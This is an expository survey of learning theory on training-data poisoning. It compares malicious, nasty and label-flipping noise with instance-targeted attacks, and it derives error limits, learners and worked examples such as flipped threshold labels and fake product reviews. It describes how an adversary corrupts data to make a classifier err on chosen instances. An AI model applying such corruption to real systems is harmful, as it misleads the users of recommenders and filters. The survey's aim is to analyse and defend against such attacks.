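# Data poisoning aimed at chosen instances, compared with malicious noise that raises average error

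## Corrupted training data and two ways to count a learner's failures

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning program learns from. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam or wanted mail, and a recommendation engine learns from ratings and purchases. Anyone who can contribute messages or ratings can influence what the program does later without touching its code. Researchers in learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a program needs to learn a rule, have worked on corrupted examples since 1985.

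An adversary who corrupts training data may want the program to make as many errors as possible, or may care only about a single case. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, mention a company that advertises through a recommendation engine and would gain if the engine rated the company's product highly or a competitor's poorly. The company doesn't care how the engine rates other products. The classical theorems limit how much corruption can raise a program's overall error rate, but a program with a low overall error rate can still be certain to fail on that one product. General definitions for attacks on a known instance appeared only in 2021.

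### Learning a rule from labelled examples

An instance is an item to be classified, such as a message, a product or a loan application. Each instance x has a label y, which is 0 or 1, and the pair (x, y) is an example. Examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. The learner A is a procedure that turns a training sample S of n such examples into a classifier A(S), which assigns a label A(S)(x) to every instance x, including those not in S. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new random example from D.

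If labels could follow any pattern, we could infer nothing about the other labels from the n labels in S. The theory therefore starts with a hypothesis class, the set of rules under consideration. Suppose that instances are numbers and that each rule is an interval, which labels every number between two endpoints 1 and every other number 0. The amount of data needed to learn a class depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of instances that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2. Intervals can label the numbers 1 and 2 in all four ways, because some interval contains both, some contains neither, and others contain only one or only the other. They can't label any three numbers in every way, because an interval that contains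 the outer two also contains the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 never occurs.

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, a learner succeeds on a class if, for every ε and δ above zero, there is a sample size n such that, for every distribution and every labeling rule in the class, A(S) has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S. The δ allows for an unlucky sample, and the ε for instances too rare to appear in it. Only classes of finite VC dimension d have such a learner, and for them it is enough to choose a rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on S. When some rule makes no mistakes, the error after n examples is at most about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor, as Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) recall in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*.

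The d/n figure applies to the *realizable* setting, in which some rule in the class makes no errors on clean data. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption. For example, two loan applicants with identical files may have different outcomes, and then no rule can be right about both. OPT is the lowest error of any rule in the class on clean data. An agnostic learner aims for an error close to OPT, and its excess error is the amount by which its error exceeds OPT. "Realizable" and "agnostic" describe the data before any tampering, so even in a realizable problem the adversary may produce a sample that no rule in the class fits.

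A *proper* learner must output a rule from the class, while an *improper* one may output something else, most often a majority vote of rules from the class. The resulting rule may not belong to the class. For example, suppose the class consists of intervals and three of them vote: 0 to 1, 2 to 3, and 0 to 3. Numbers between 0 and 1 get two votes, as do numbers between 2 and 3, but 1.5 gets only one, so the winning rule consists of two separate intervals. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) concede that improper classifiers may be harder to interpret and slower to run, but their best guarantee against targeted attacks relies on an improper classifier.

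### Models of corruption since 1985

The mildest model, random label noise, has no adversary. Each label flips with probability η, independently of everything else, where η is below one half. These errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy at any noise rate clearly below one half.

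In *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, Valiant (1985) introduced a model, now called malicious noise, in which an adversary chooses what the corrupted examples contain. The n examples are generated in turn, each starting with an instance drawn from D. With probability η, the adversary replaces it with any instance and label; otherwise, the learner receives the instance with its true label. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution, the learner's internal state and all the examples so far, but not future draws. Blanc and colleagues also define a stronger variant in which the adversary knows future draws too. Valiant suspected that learning in such conditions "is only feasible with very low error rates". Kearns and Li proved much of this in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, presented at a conference in 1988 and published in full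 in 1993.

With malicious noise, the adversary replaces the whole example, not just its label. In Kearns and Li's set-up, the learner requests either a positive or a negative example of the target rule, and on an error the adversary may answer with any point, even one that has probability zero in clean data. A malicious example can have a false label, a very unusual instance, or both. It can also have a correct label and do harm through the choice of instance alone. Malicious noise at rate η forces an average error of the order of η, however much data the learner has, whereas random label noise at a rate of 30 percent need not prevent high accuracy.

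Under malicious noise, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples, which gives the learner some protection. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002; conference version 1999) removes that protection by letting the adversary see the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace with arbitrary ones.

An adversary that can choose which examples to corrupt can delete specific information from the sample. Suppose that a sample of 1,000 examples contains ten of some rare kind, and that η = 0.01. Under nasty noise, the adversary can replace exactly those ten, leaving the learner with either no true information about the rare kind or ten false examples of it. Under malicious noise, about ten positions are selected at random, and the probability that any of them holds a rare example is just under 10 percent. The adversary can still insert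 about ten false examples, but in most samples all ten true ones remain. Blanc and colleagues therefore describe malicious noise as additive, because the adversary can add false examples but can't choose which true ones to remove.

In the original definition, the number of examples that a nasty adversary replaces is random. It follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of the η-coin, so nasty and malicious noise corrupt the same number of examples on average. In the sample of 1,000, that number would usually be between 4 and 16. In most work on targeted attacks, the adversary can instead replace any number of examples up to ηn. The two conventions differ little for large n, because the random number stays proportionally close to ηn.

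Other models give the adversary less power. In label flipping, the adversary can choose any examples after seeing the sample but can only reverse their labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) treats this as a restricted form of nasty noise, and determines the lowest average error that classifiers with randomized predictions can reach under label flipping, malicious noise and nasty noise. Other adversaries leave the clean sample intact and only add to it. Blum and colleagues let the adversary add any number of examples, provided that all of them are correctly labeled.

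| Model | What may change | Which examples | What the adversary knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Label only | Each with probability η, by chance | There is no adversary |
| Label flipping | Label only | Up to ηn, at the adversary's choice | The whole clean sample |
| Malicious noise | Instance and label | Each with probability η, by chance | Target rule, distribution, learner, examples so far |
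| Nasty noise | Instance and label | About ηn, at the adversary's choice | Target rule, distribution, learner, whole clean sample |
| Adding examples | Nothing in the clean sample; new examples join it | None | The whole clean sample; in targeted versions also the test instance |
| Instance-targeted replacement | Instance and label | Up to ηn, at the adversary's choice | As under nasty noise, and the test instance too |

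### An adversary who knows the test instance

The last row of the table differs from nasty noise only in its fixed limit of ηn corrupted examples and in what the adversary knows. Marco Barreno and colleagues first considered an adversary who targets a particular test instance in 2006, in a paper on whether machine learning can be secure. From 2017 on, several theoretical papers showed how corruption can raise the chance of error on one given instance, say from 0.01 to 0.5. Hanneke and colleagues point out that those papers did not address what fraction of all instances is vulnerable to such an attack. Blum and colleagues gave that question its formal treatment in 2021, as did Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody at the same time in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*. Gao and colleagues define targeted adversaries who replace, relabel, add or remove examples, and describe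 the kind that replaces examples as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set the game out in five steps:

1. The adversary selects a distribution D over labelled examples.
2. A training sample S of n examples and one test example (x, y) come independently from D.
3. The adversary looks at both and changes up to ηn of the examples in S, which produces a corrupted sample S′.
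4. The learner receives S′, and nothing else, and outputs the classifier A(S′).
5. The learner succeeds if A(S′)(x) = y and fails otherwise.

The learner doesn't know which x the adversary is targeting, so it has to guard against attacks on every instance at once. The adversary may prepare a different S′ for each x. No real seller sees an entire training set, let alone the distribution behind it, but a guarantee against an adversary who sees both also covers anyone who knows less.

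Step 3 breaks the assumption in ordinary learning theory, including the PAC model, that the test instance is independent of the training data. Under that assumption, training produces one classifier, and if its error is 1 percent, a random instance has a 1 percent chance of getting a wrong label. When S′ depends on x, there is no single classifier whose error could be measured, because each test instance gets its own classifier, trained on data that somebody prepared with that instance in mind.

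### Average error and targeted risk

Take nasty noise with a fixed budget, so that S′ ranges over all samples that differ from S in at most ηn examples, and write c(x) for the true label of x. The usual way to count failures is the worst-case average error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\,\max_{S'}\ \Pr_{x}\big[A(S')(x)\neq c(x)\big]\Big]$$

Blanc and colleagues use this quantity, with the binomial budget, under the name of expected error. The targeted risk, which Hanneke and colleagues define, is

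$$\Pr_{S,\,x}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ gives } A(S')(x)\neq c(x)\big]$$

The average error and the targeted risk differ only in when the adversary chooses the corrupted sample S′. In the average error, the adversary chooses S′ after S is drawn but before x is, so it picks the one S′ that does the most damage across all test instances. In the targeted risk, the adversary chooses S′ after both S and x are drawn, so it can pick a different S′ for each x. An instance is *attackable* if some corruption within the budget makes the learner err on it. The targeted risk is the probability that a random test instance is attackable.

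The two numbers can differ widely. Suppose D gives equal weight to four instances, and the budget allows any one of four corruptions of S, each of which makes the learner err on a different one of the four instances and on nothing else. Whichever corruption the adversary chooses, the trained classifier is wrong on one instance in four, so the average error is 25 percent. An adversary who sees x before choosing can always pick the corruption that makes the learner err on x, so the targeted risk is 100 percent.

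The targeted risk is never the smaller of the two. For any S and any permitted S′, every instance that A(S′) gets wrong is attackable, because S′ itself is a successful attack on it. The error of A(S′) is therefore at most the probability of the attackable set. This holds for the worst S′ too, and averaging over S preserves the inequality. The two quantities are equal when a single S′ makes the learner wrong on every attackable instance. One example is a learner that ignores its data and always answers 0. Corruption cannot change its answers, so both quantities equal the share of instances whose true label is 1. The quantities are also equal at η = 0, where both reduce to the learner's ordinary error. When η > 0, neither can fall below the ordinary error, because the adversary can leave the data unchanged.

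The learner that always answers 0 has one of the two properties that protection against a targeted attack requires. It has perfect *prediction stability*, which means that predictions on most test instances stay the same under any corruption within the budget. What it lacks is accuracy. Hanneke and colleagues make the relation exact. Let ρ be the learner's ordinary error and λ the probability that some corruption changes the prediction on a random instance. Then

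$$\max(\rho,\lambda)\ \le\ \text{targeted risk}\ \le\ \rho+\lambda$$

The upper bound holds because there are two ways an instance can be attackable. Either the learner already errs on it when trained on clean data, which has probability ρ, or it answers correctly and some corruption changes the answer, which has probability at most λ. For the lower bound, if some S′ changes the prediction on x, the two predictions cannot both be right. The learner therefore errs on x when trained on at least one of S′ and the untouched S, so x is attackable. One can thus study stability without knowing any true labels, and add the ordinary error afterwards.

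For a randomized learner, it also matters whether the adversary sees the learner's random bits before choosing S′. Gao and colleagues assume by default that it does. Their "weak" adversary must choose S′ first, and the learner then trains with fresh randomness, so each instance has a probability of failure under the worst S′ instead of being either attackable or safe. The two settings, which Chornomaz and colleagues call public and private randomness, are equivalent for a deterministic learner.

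Papers also differ in how they treat the draw of S. Some average the risk over it, as the formulas above do. Others follow the PAC pattern and require the risk to be at most ε for all but a δ fraction of samples. Since the risk never exceeds 1, a PAC-style guarantee implies an average risk of at most ε + δ. Conversely, an average risk of at most εδ implies the PAC-style guarantee, by Markov's inequality.

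### Symbols

Throughout, n is the number of training examples, η is the corruption budget as a fraction of n, and d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. The adversary may corrupt up to ηn examples, which is 50 when n = 10,000 and η = 0.005. If n < 1/η, the adversary cannot corrupt even one example, so theorems about targeted attacks often require n ≥ 1/η.

The literature is less uniform, in letters and in names:

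| Work | Training examples | Amount of corruption | Name for the targeted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bshouty and colleagues | m | η, a fraction | None; they study average error |
| Gao and colleagues | m | b(m), a count equal to ηn | Targeted poisoning risk |
| Blum and colleagues | m | t, the number of added examples, or no limit | Attackable rate |
| Hanneke and colleagues | n | η, a fraction | Adversarial risk |

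The letter d needs the most care because Gao and colleagues use it for the dimension of the instance space, while Blanc and colleagues use it for the number of bits in an instance. "Adversarial risk" is also ambiguous because researchers who study test-time attacks use similar language for adversaries who alter the test instance. Instance-targeted poisoning changes only the training data.

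## Average error under malicious and nasty noise

An adversary who must use one corrupted sample for all test instances can raise average error by only a limited amount. The lowest average error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, or about 11.1 percent and 20 percent at η = 0.1. More data cannot take a learner below these limits, but a learner with enough data and unlimited computing time can get arbitrarily close to them. These results assume the realizable setting, so any error that remains with unlimited data is due to the adversary.

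### Two rules that look the same to the learner

Take two instances, u and v, and two rules from the class. Both rules label u 0, but they disagree about v. The distribution D gives v the probability ε and u the rest. Under malicious noise, the adversary can use every opportunity in the same way, by inserting v with the wrong label. Each position in the sample then holds

- u with its true label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
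- v with its true label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- v with the false label, with probability η.

When η = (1 − η)ε, or equivalently ε = η/(1 − η), the true and false labels of v are equally common. The sample then has the same distribution whichever rule is true, so even an infinite sample gives no information about v's label. A deterministic classifier must label v either 0 or 1, and its error is ε if that label is wrong. Under one of the two rules, the label is wrong at least half the time, so no learner can guarantee an error below ε with confidence above one half.

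With η = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, the adversary controls about 100 positions and fills them all with false copies of v. One ninth of the other 900 examples, again about 100, are true copies of v.

Kearns and Li proved this limit for their own set-up, where the learner requests positive and negative examples separately and the proof uses four instances instead of two. They solve the equation for the noise rate η, which shows that a learner that must achieve an error below ε can tolerate only rates below ε/(1 + ε). For example, 90 percent accuracy requires a noise rate below about 10 percent. An adversary with a higher rate than it needs can toss a biased coin to decide when to let a true example through.

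Under nasty noise the adversary can corrupt the copies of v themselves. Let v have probability 2η. Whenever v appears in the clean sample, the adversary reverses its label with probability ½. Each position is therefore corrupted with probability 2η × ½ = η, independently of the others, which matches the binomial budget that the model allows. The labels of v are now random whichever rule is true, and a deterministic classifier that guesses v's label wrongly has error 2η. Among 1,000 examples with η = 0.1, v appears about 200 times, and the adversary reverses about 100 of those labels. Bshouty and colleagues proved that the limit of 2η holds for every non-trivial class. Since this adversary changes only labels, label flipping has the same limit.

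Nasty noise raises average error roughly twice as much as malicious noise, because reversing a label both removes a true example and adds a false one, while malicious noise only adds false examples.

### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

A simple method, empirical risk minimization, reaches both limits. It picks the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest examples in the corrupted sample S′. Suppose a nasty adversary has replaced at most ηn examples.

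1. The true rule c agrees with every clean example, so it disagrees with S′ on at most ηn examples.
2. The chosen rule h has the fewest disagreements of all, so it also disagrees with S′ on at most ηn examples.
3. Now put the original examples back. Each of the ηn restored examples can add at most one mistake, so h errs on at most 2ηn examples of the clean sample S.

It remains to get from the clean sample to new instances. S is an ordinary random sample from D, but h is not independent of it, because the adversary looked at S and then steered the learner towards h. The standard theorem on VC dimension deals with this by covering every rule in the class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of each rule differs from its share of mistakes on S by at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). Wherever in the class the adversary steers the learner, therefore,

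$$\text{error}(h)\ \le\ 2\eta + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

For malicious noise, the same count gives the smaller limit. The rule h disagrees with at most about ηn examples, and about (1 − η)n examples are clean. Even if all the disagreements fall on clean examples, h is wrong on at most about η/(1 − η) of them. The clean examples alone form a random sample from D, because the adversary's positions were chosen at random.

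The VC dimension d appears only in the sampling error, which shrinks to zero as n grows. Classes with d = 2 and d = 2,000 therefore have the same limit of 2η, although the second needs about a thousand times as many examples to get equally close. Blanc and colleagues point out that a learner with unlimited time can reach an error of order η on exactly the classes it could learn from clean data, which are those with finite VC dimension.

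Getting very close to the limit requires many more examples. By the bound above, a learner needs on the order of d/γ² examples to reach an error of 2η + γ. If an error of 2.02η + γ is acceptable, a finer version of the VC theorem, which Blanc uses, reduces this to about d/γ, up to a logarithmic factor. Some of the increase near the limit is unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed that learning under malicious noise takes on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the distance between the noise rate and the ceiling ε/(1 + ε). Halving Δ quadruples ε/Δ² but only doubles d/Δ, so very close to the ceiling most of the examples are needed to overcome the noise, and the complexity of the class matters less.

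For finite classes, Kearns and Li showed that when η < ε/4, any rule that fits all but a fraction ε/2 of a large enough corrupted sample has error below ε with high probability. A rule with error ε or more agrees with a random example from the corrupted source with probability at most (1 − η)(1 − ε) + η, which is at most 1 − 3ε/4. It is therefore very unlikely to fit a fraction 1 − ε/2 of a large sample. Because the learner doesn't have to find the best rule, this leaves room for fast algorithms that find a good one.

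### What randomized predictions gain

The argument with u and v assumes that the classifier always gives v the same label. A classifier that labels v by a fair coin toss each time is wrong half the time under either rule, so its error on v is half that of a classifier that always gives v the wrong label. For malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no randomized classifier can do better than ½·η/(1 − η), which is half the deterministic limit. They could reach this bound only with a sample larger than the set of possible instances, which lets the learner memorize labels. With a number of examples proportional to d, they achieved an error of 6/7 of the deterministic limit, and they asked whether the gap between 6/7 and 1/2 could be closed.

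Blanc closed this gap in April 2026. For every class of VC dimension d and every γ > 0, his learner uses O(d/γ²) examples to reach an error of at most ½·η/(1 − η) + γ under malicious noise. At a noise rate of η = 0.1, the limit falls from 11.1 percent to about 5.6 percent.

The learner looks for a randomized classifier h whose expected number of mistakes on the examples that fit a rule is at most half the number of examples that don't fit it. The same h must satisfy this for every rule in the class, because the true rule is unknown. At most about ηn examples don't fit the true rule, so h makes at most about ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n clean examples, an error rate of at most about ½·η/(1 − η).

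Blanc's proof that such a classifier exists treats the search as a game in which one player picks h and an opponent picks the rule that makes h perform worst. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, some randomized h does well enough against every rule if, for each way of drawing the rule at random, some h does well enough on average. A suitable h amplifies the majority among the randomly drawn rules. With probability 16/19, it draws seven rules and predicts their majority label, and otherwise it draws one rule and follows it. If 60 percent of the rules vote for label 1 on some instance, h predicts 1 about 69 percent of the time. If the vote is tied, h predicts each label with equal probability.

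To find h, the learner starts with any rule, looks for the rule in the class that violates the property most, mixes that rule into the vote with a small weight, and repeats. About 1/γ rounds are enough, and each takes one search for a rule with the fewest disagreements. This procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classic method of convex optimization. Blanc credits a query to ChatGPT-5 for the connection.

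The same classifier also beats the deterministic limit under nasty noise. It makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the examples that the adversary left alone, and at most ηn on the originals of those it replaced, so its error on the clean sample is at most 3η/2. Blanc proved that no learner can do better if it has to work for every distribution. The adversary in this proof uses two instances, r and w, that each have probability about η, among many rare ones. It replaces nearly all copies of w with falsely labelled copies of r. The labels of r are then evenly split, which adds η/2 to the learner's error. The few remaining copies of w carry the wrong label, and w now looks exactly like the many rare instances whose labels are correct. The learner's best strategy is to trust all of those labels, so it always misclassifies w, which adds another η. Because this construction needs many rare instances,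 the lower limit is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension therefore has some effect on the limit, unlike in the deterministic case.

A learner that knew D would detect that w had almost vanished. Blanc gives a different learner for this case, with an error of at most η + γ. For each rule in the class, it calculates how many examples the adversary must have changed if that rule were true, counting both labels that contradict the rule and instances that appear more often in the sample than they should under D. It then picks a randomized classifier whose distance from each rule is no greater than the amount of corruption calculated for that rule. Instead of knowing D exactly, the learner can use an uncorrupted sample of unlabelled instances, which must be somewhat larger than the labelled sample. Nobody has yet found an efficient way to run this learner,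 even with a fast way to find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

| Model | Deterministic predictions | At η = 0.1 | Randomized predictions | At η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | 11.1% | ½·η/(1 − η) | 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, any distribution | 2η | 20% | 3η/2 | 15% |
| Nasty noise, known distribution | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |
| Label flipping | 2η | 20% | η | 10% |

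The deterministic limits depend on a single instance, v, that has a large probability. If no instance has a probability above some small p, the learner can toss the coin for each instance in advance and keep the result. Lucky and unlucky tosses then nearly cancel out across the many instances, so the resulting deterministic classifier's error exceeds the randomized one's only by order √p. The randomized column of the table is therefore more relevant for data where exact repetitions are rare, even if the classifier must be deterministic.

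Randomized learning is less simple, though. The fewest-disagreements learner is proper, and it is optimal among deterministic learners for all the models in the table. With randomized predictions, no single learner is optimal for all the models, and proper learners cannot always reach the optimal error. Suppose there are ten instances, each rule labels exactly one of them 1, and η = 0.1. If D is uniform over the nine instances whose true label is 0, the adversary can insert the tenth with label 0, so that all ten appear equally often with label 0. A proper learner has to pick among the ten rules, even if it picks at random, so it gives some rule a weight of at most one tenth. If that rule is the true one, the learner's error is at least 10 percent, well above the 5.6 percent limit. The classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors here, but it is not in the class.

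No single learner achieves the optimal guarantee under every noise model. Suppose that every example is the same instance and that two thirds of the labels are 1. Malicious noise at rate 1/3 could have produced this sample from a true label of 1, so the optimal guarantee for malicious noise requires the learner to predict 1 at least three quarters of the time. Label flipping at rate 2/3 could have produced the same sample from a true label of 0, so the optimal guarantee for label flipping requires the learner to predict 1 at most two thirds of the time.

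### Reaching the limits in reasonable time

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements may take far too long, since the obvious method is to try every rule. Kearns and Li found evidence that the problem is hard even for simple classes such as conjunctions, which are rules like "label 1 if the message contains a link and does not contain the recipient's name". They showed that a fast learner that outputs a conjunction and tolerates close to the optimal malicious noise rate would yield a better approximation algorithm for set cover, the much-studied problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the given sets as possible.

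For some classes, a fast learner can tolerate malicious noise at a rate within a constant factor of the highest rate any learner can tolerate. One example is the class of symmetric functions, which label a string of bits according to how many of the bits are 1. The learner can count, for each possible number of ones, how many examples carry each label, and predict the more common label. Kearns and Li proved that this method tolerates malicious noise at rates up to ε/8.

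They also found a way to make any fast learner for clean data somewhat tolerant of malicious noise. If the learner needs s examples and the noise rate is (ln s)/s, a fresh sample of that size has a chance of about 1/s of containing no corrupted examples. The method therefore runs the learner many times on fresh samples, tests the resulting rules on further examples, and keeps the rule with the fewest disagreements. A learner for a class of VC dimension 100 needs on the order of 1,000 examples to reach an error of 10 percent. With 1,000 examples, the method tolerates noise of about 0.7 percent, while the ceiling on malicious noise for that error is about 9 percent. A higher VC dimension does not affect the deterministic limits, but it greatly reduces the noise that this method can handle.

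Linear separators are the best-studied case. They label a point in space according to which side of a plane it lies on (a hyperplane, if there are more than three dimensions). Fast algorithms usually replace the number of mistakes, which is hard to minimize, with a smoother penalty that grows with the distance of a misclassified point from the plane. An adversary can exploit this by placing a few corrupted points very far out. Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013), in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*, got round the problem by working only near the plane:

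1. Start with a rough separator.
2. Keep only the examples in a band around it.
3. Reduce the weight of examples that together spread out further in some direction than clean data would.
4. Among the separators close to the current one, choose the one with the smallest penalty on the weighted examples.
5. Make the band narrower by a constant factor and repeat.

The method assumes that D is log-concave, a family that includes the normal distribution and the uniform distribution on a ball, and that D has the same spread in every direction. For such distributions, the current separator and the true one disagree mostly near the current plane, so the learner can ignore distant points with little loss of accuracy. The adversary can concentrate all its corrupted examples in the band. A band of width b contains a share of the clean data proportional to b, so the noise rate inside it can rise to about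 η/b. If the learner stops narrowing the band while b is still a large multiple of η, that rate stays below a small constant. Each round therefore only has to learn a separator to constant accuracy inside the band, which shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor. After about log(1/ε) rounds the error is below ε, as long as η is at most some constant times ε. This noise tolerance is the best possible up to the constant, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The earlier fast algorithm for these distributions, which Adam Klivans, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published in 2009, tolerated only noise rates of order ε³, and its tolerance fell slowly as the dimension grew.

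Strings of bits are harder for this approach because their distribution is not smooth. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) studies linear separators over such strings and extends its main result to nasty noise. The extension combines outlier removal with a 2025 theorem by Guy Blanc and Gregory Valiant. According to that theorem, an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it is essentially no stronger than one who must choose a corrupted distribution beforehand, provided that the set of possible instances is finite and the learner can draw polynomially more examples.

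### Is nasty noise harder for fast learners?

If learners have no time limit, their errors under malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two or three. Blanc and colleagues asked whether this also holds for learners that must run in time polynomial in the number of bits describing an instance. The answer depends on whether the learner must handle every distribution D or only one fixed distribution.

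If the learner must work for every distribution, malicious and nasty noise are equally hard in the following sense. Any fast learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be turned into a fast learner with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. This formula gives 2η when ε is the deterministic optimum, η/(1 − η), and 3η/2 when ε is Blanc's randomized optimum. These are the best possible errors under nasty noise for deterministic and randomized learners, respectively.

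The formula comes from the one difference between the two kinds of noise, which is that malicious noise only adds examples, while nasty noise also removes a fraction η of the clean ones. Clean data with some examples removed look like clean data from another distribution, and the learner works for every distribution. Its error is therefore at most ε on the remaining 1 − η of the original distribution, but it may always be wrong on the removed η.

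This reasoning covers an adversary who chooses a corrupted distribution in advance. The theorem of Blanc and Gregory Valiant extends it to one who looks at the sample first, but the number of examples needed then grows too quickly as δ shrinks. With clean data, the standard fix is to split the data into parts, train a classifier on each part except the last, and use the last part to pick a good one. A nasty adversary sees all the parts together and can coordinate its corruptions across them, and Blanc and colleagues give an example in which this fix fails. They found another way to make the learner reliable, which works under nasty noise in general.

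But when the distribution is fixed, nasty noise can be much harder for fast learners to handle than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. For any number r, however large, they construct a class that a fast learner can learn to high accuracy under the uniform distribution with malicious noise at some rate η. With nasty noise at rate η/r, no fast learner can reach even 51 percent accuracy on that class under the same distribution.

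The construction hides a secret key in the labels. The labels of a small fraction of the instances give an encoded version of the key, with each bit repeated many times. All other labels look random without the key but are easy to compute with it. The code uses only codewords with very few 1s, so a nasty adversary can turn every 1 into a 0 by changing only a small fraction of the labels. The learner then sees only zeros, whatever the key was. A malicious adversary can't remove the 1s. It can only add contradictory 0s next to them, so the learner can tell which bits are unreliable. Even if a large share of the bits are unreliable, the code lets the learner compile a short list of candidate keys and test them on the remaining instances.

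This protection disappears if D can be anything, because D might never produce the instances that carry the 1s. The malicious adversary would then only have to add zeros.

The fast learner in this construction gets information from contradictory examples, but many algorithms don't. Blanc and colleagues say that a learner *ignores contradictory examples* if adding both (x, 0) and (x, 1) to the sample doesn't change its output. The fewest-disagreements rule has this property if it breaks ties consistently, since each contradictory pair adds one disagreement to every candidate rule. Algorithms that use the data only to estimate correlations between the labels and features of the instances also have it, because the two examples cancel out.

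If a fast learner that ignores contradictions succeeds under malicious noise at rate η, even under a fixed distribution, then some fast learner achieves nearly the same accuracy under nasty noise at any rate below η/2. This holds because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by corrupting twice as many examples. If the nasty adversary replaces 50 true examples with 50 false ones, the malicious adversary can add 50 examples that contradict the true ones, so that the learner ignores both, and then add the 50 false examples, for a total of 100 corruptions. Blanc and colleagues proved, again assuming one-way functions, that no general conversion of this kind can improve on the factor of two. They constructed the class with the unbounded gap specifically to show that such a gap exists, and it remains open whether learners that use contradictions have an advantage on any natural class.

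## Why a bound on average error does not protect a chosen instance

Each corrupted sample S′ produces one classifier, which errs on some set of instances E(S′). Under nasty noise, the fewest-disagreements learner with enough data keeps the probability of every such set below about 2η. But an adversary who knows the test instance needs only one of these sets to contain it, however small that set is. The attackable instances are therefore the union of the sets E(S′) over all permitted corruptions, and the probability of this union can exceed the bound that holds for each set.

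The less the sets overlap, the larger their union is. If K corrupted samples are enough to cause errors on every attackable instance, the targeted risk is at most K times the average error. K can be very large if each corruption causes errors on different instances, but if they all cause errors on the same ones, K is small and a bound on average error protects a chosen instance almost as well as a random one.

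### A threshold on a line

The overlap is large for thresholds. Suppose the instances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels an instance 1 if it is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The hypothesis class consists of all such threshold rules, so d = 1. The learner receives 10,000 examples, of which the adversary may corrupt 100 (η = 1 percent), and picks the threshold that disagrees with the fewest examples.

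The roughly 200 examples between 0.5 and 0.52 all have the label 1. To push the learner's threshold up, the adversary reverses just over half of these labels, starting with the highest examples. A threshold near 0.52 now disagrees with slightly fewer examples than the true one does, so the learner picks it and misclassifies every instance between the two, which is 2 percent of all instances, or 2η. Because of the 2η limit, the adversary can't push the threshold any further.

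The adversary can also push the threshold down to about 0.48, and the learner then errs on the 2 percent of instances just below 0.5. Every successful attack moves the threshold up or down, so the attackable instances form a strip from 0.48 to 0.52. The average error is at most about 2η, the targeted risk is about 4η, and K = 2. Some instances in the strip take fewer corruptions to attack than others. Only about 50 examples lie between 0.5 and 0.505, so about 26 corruptions are enough to make the learner mislabel an instance at 0.505.

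For any hypothesis class, Balcan and colleagues identify the instances whose labels an adversary can make uncertain. They consider all the rules that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample, and define the *region of disagreement* as the set of instances to which at least two of these rules give different labels. Suppose one of these rules, h, labels an instance x wrongly. The adversary can take the examples on which h and the true rule differ and relabel half of them according to h. The corrupted sample could then have come from either rule with the same number of corruptions, so no learner can be certain of the label of x. For thresholds, these rules lie between 0.48 and 0.52 and disagree only in that strip. In richer classes, they can differ from the true rule in many different places.

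### Fifty little-reviewed products

Balcan and colleagues motivate their work with "modern applications like recommendation engines, fake review detectors and spam filters". Chornomaz and colleagues add the example of a business or political group that feeds fake likes, shares and comments to a social network so that certain users see its content.

In a hypothetical case, a program learns from 100,000 reviews whether products are good (1) or bad (0). Each review is an example, with the product as the instance and the verdict as the label. Honest reviewers always agree about a product, so the problem is realizable. Fifty products each account for 0.08 percent of the distribution, or 80 reviews, and one well-known product accounts for the other 96 percent. The program takes a majority vote among each product's reviews. The adversary may replace 100 reviews, so η = 0.1 percent.

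If the adversary replaces 41 of a product's 80 reviews with false ones, the false reviews outnumber the true ones 41 to 39. Two products take 82 replacements, and the remaining 18 are too few for a third. The adversary can therefore make the classifier wrong about at most two products, which make up 0.16 percent of the distribution, within the 2η limit of 0.2 percent. But the adversary could have chosen any two of the fifty, so all fifty are attackable and the targeted risk is 4 percent, 25 times the average error.

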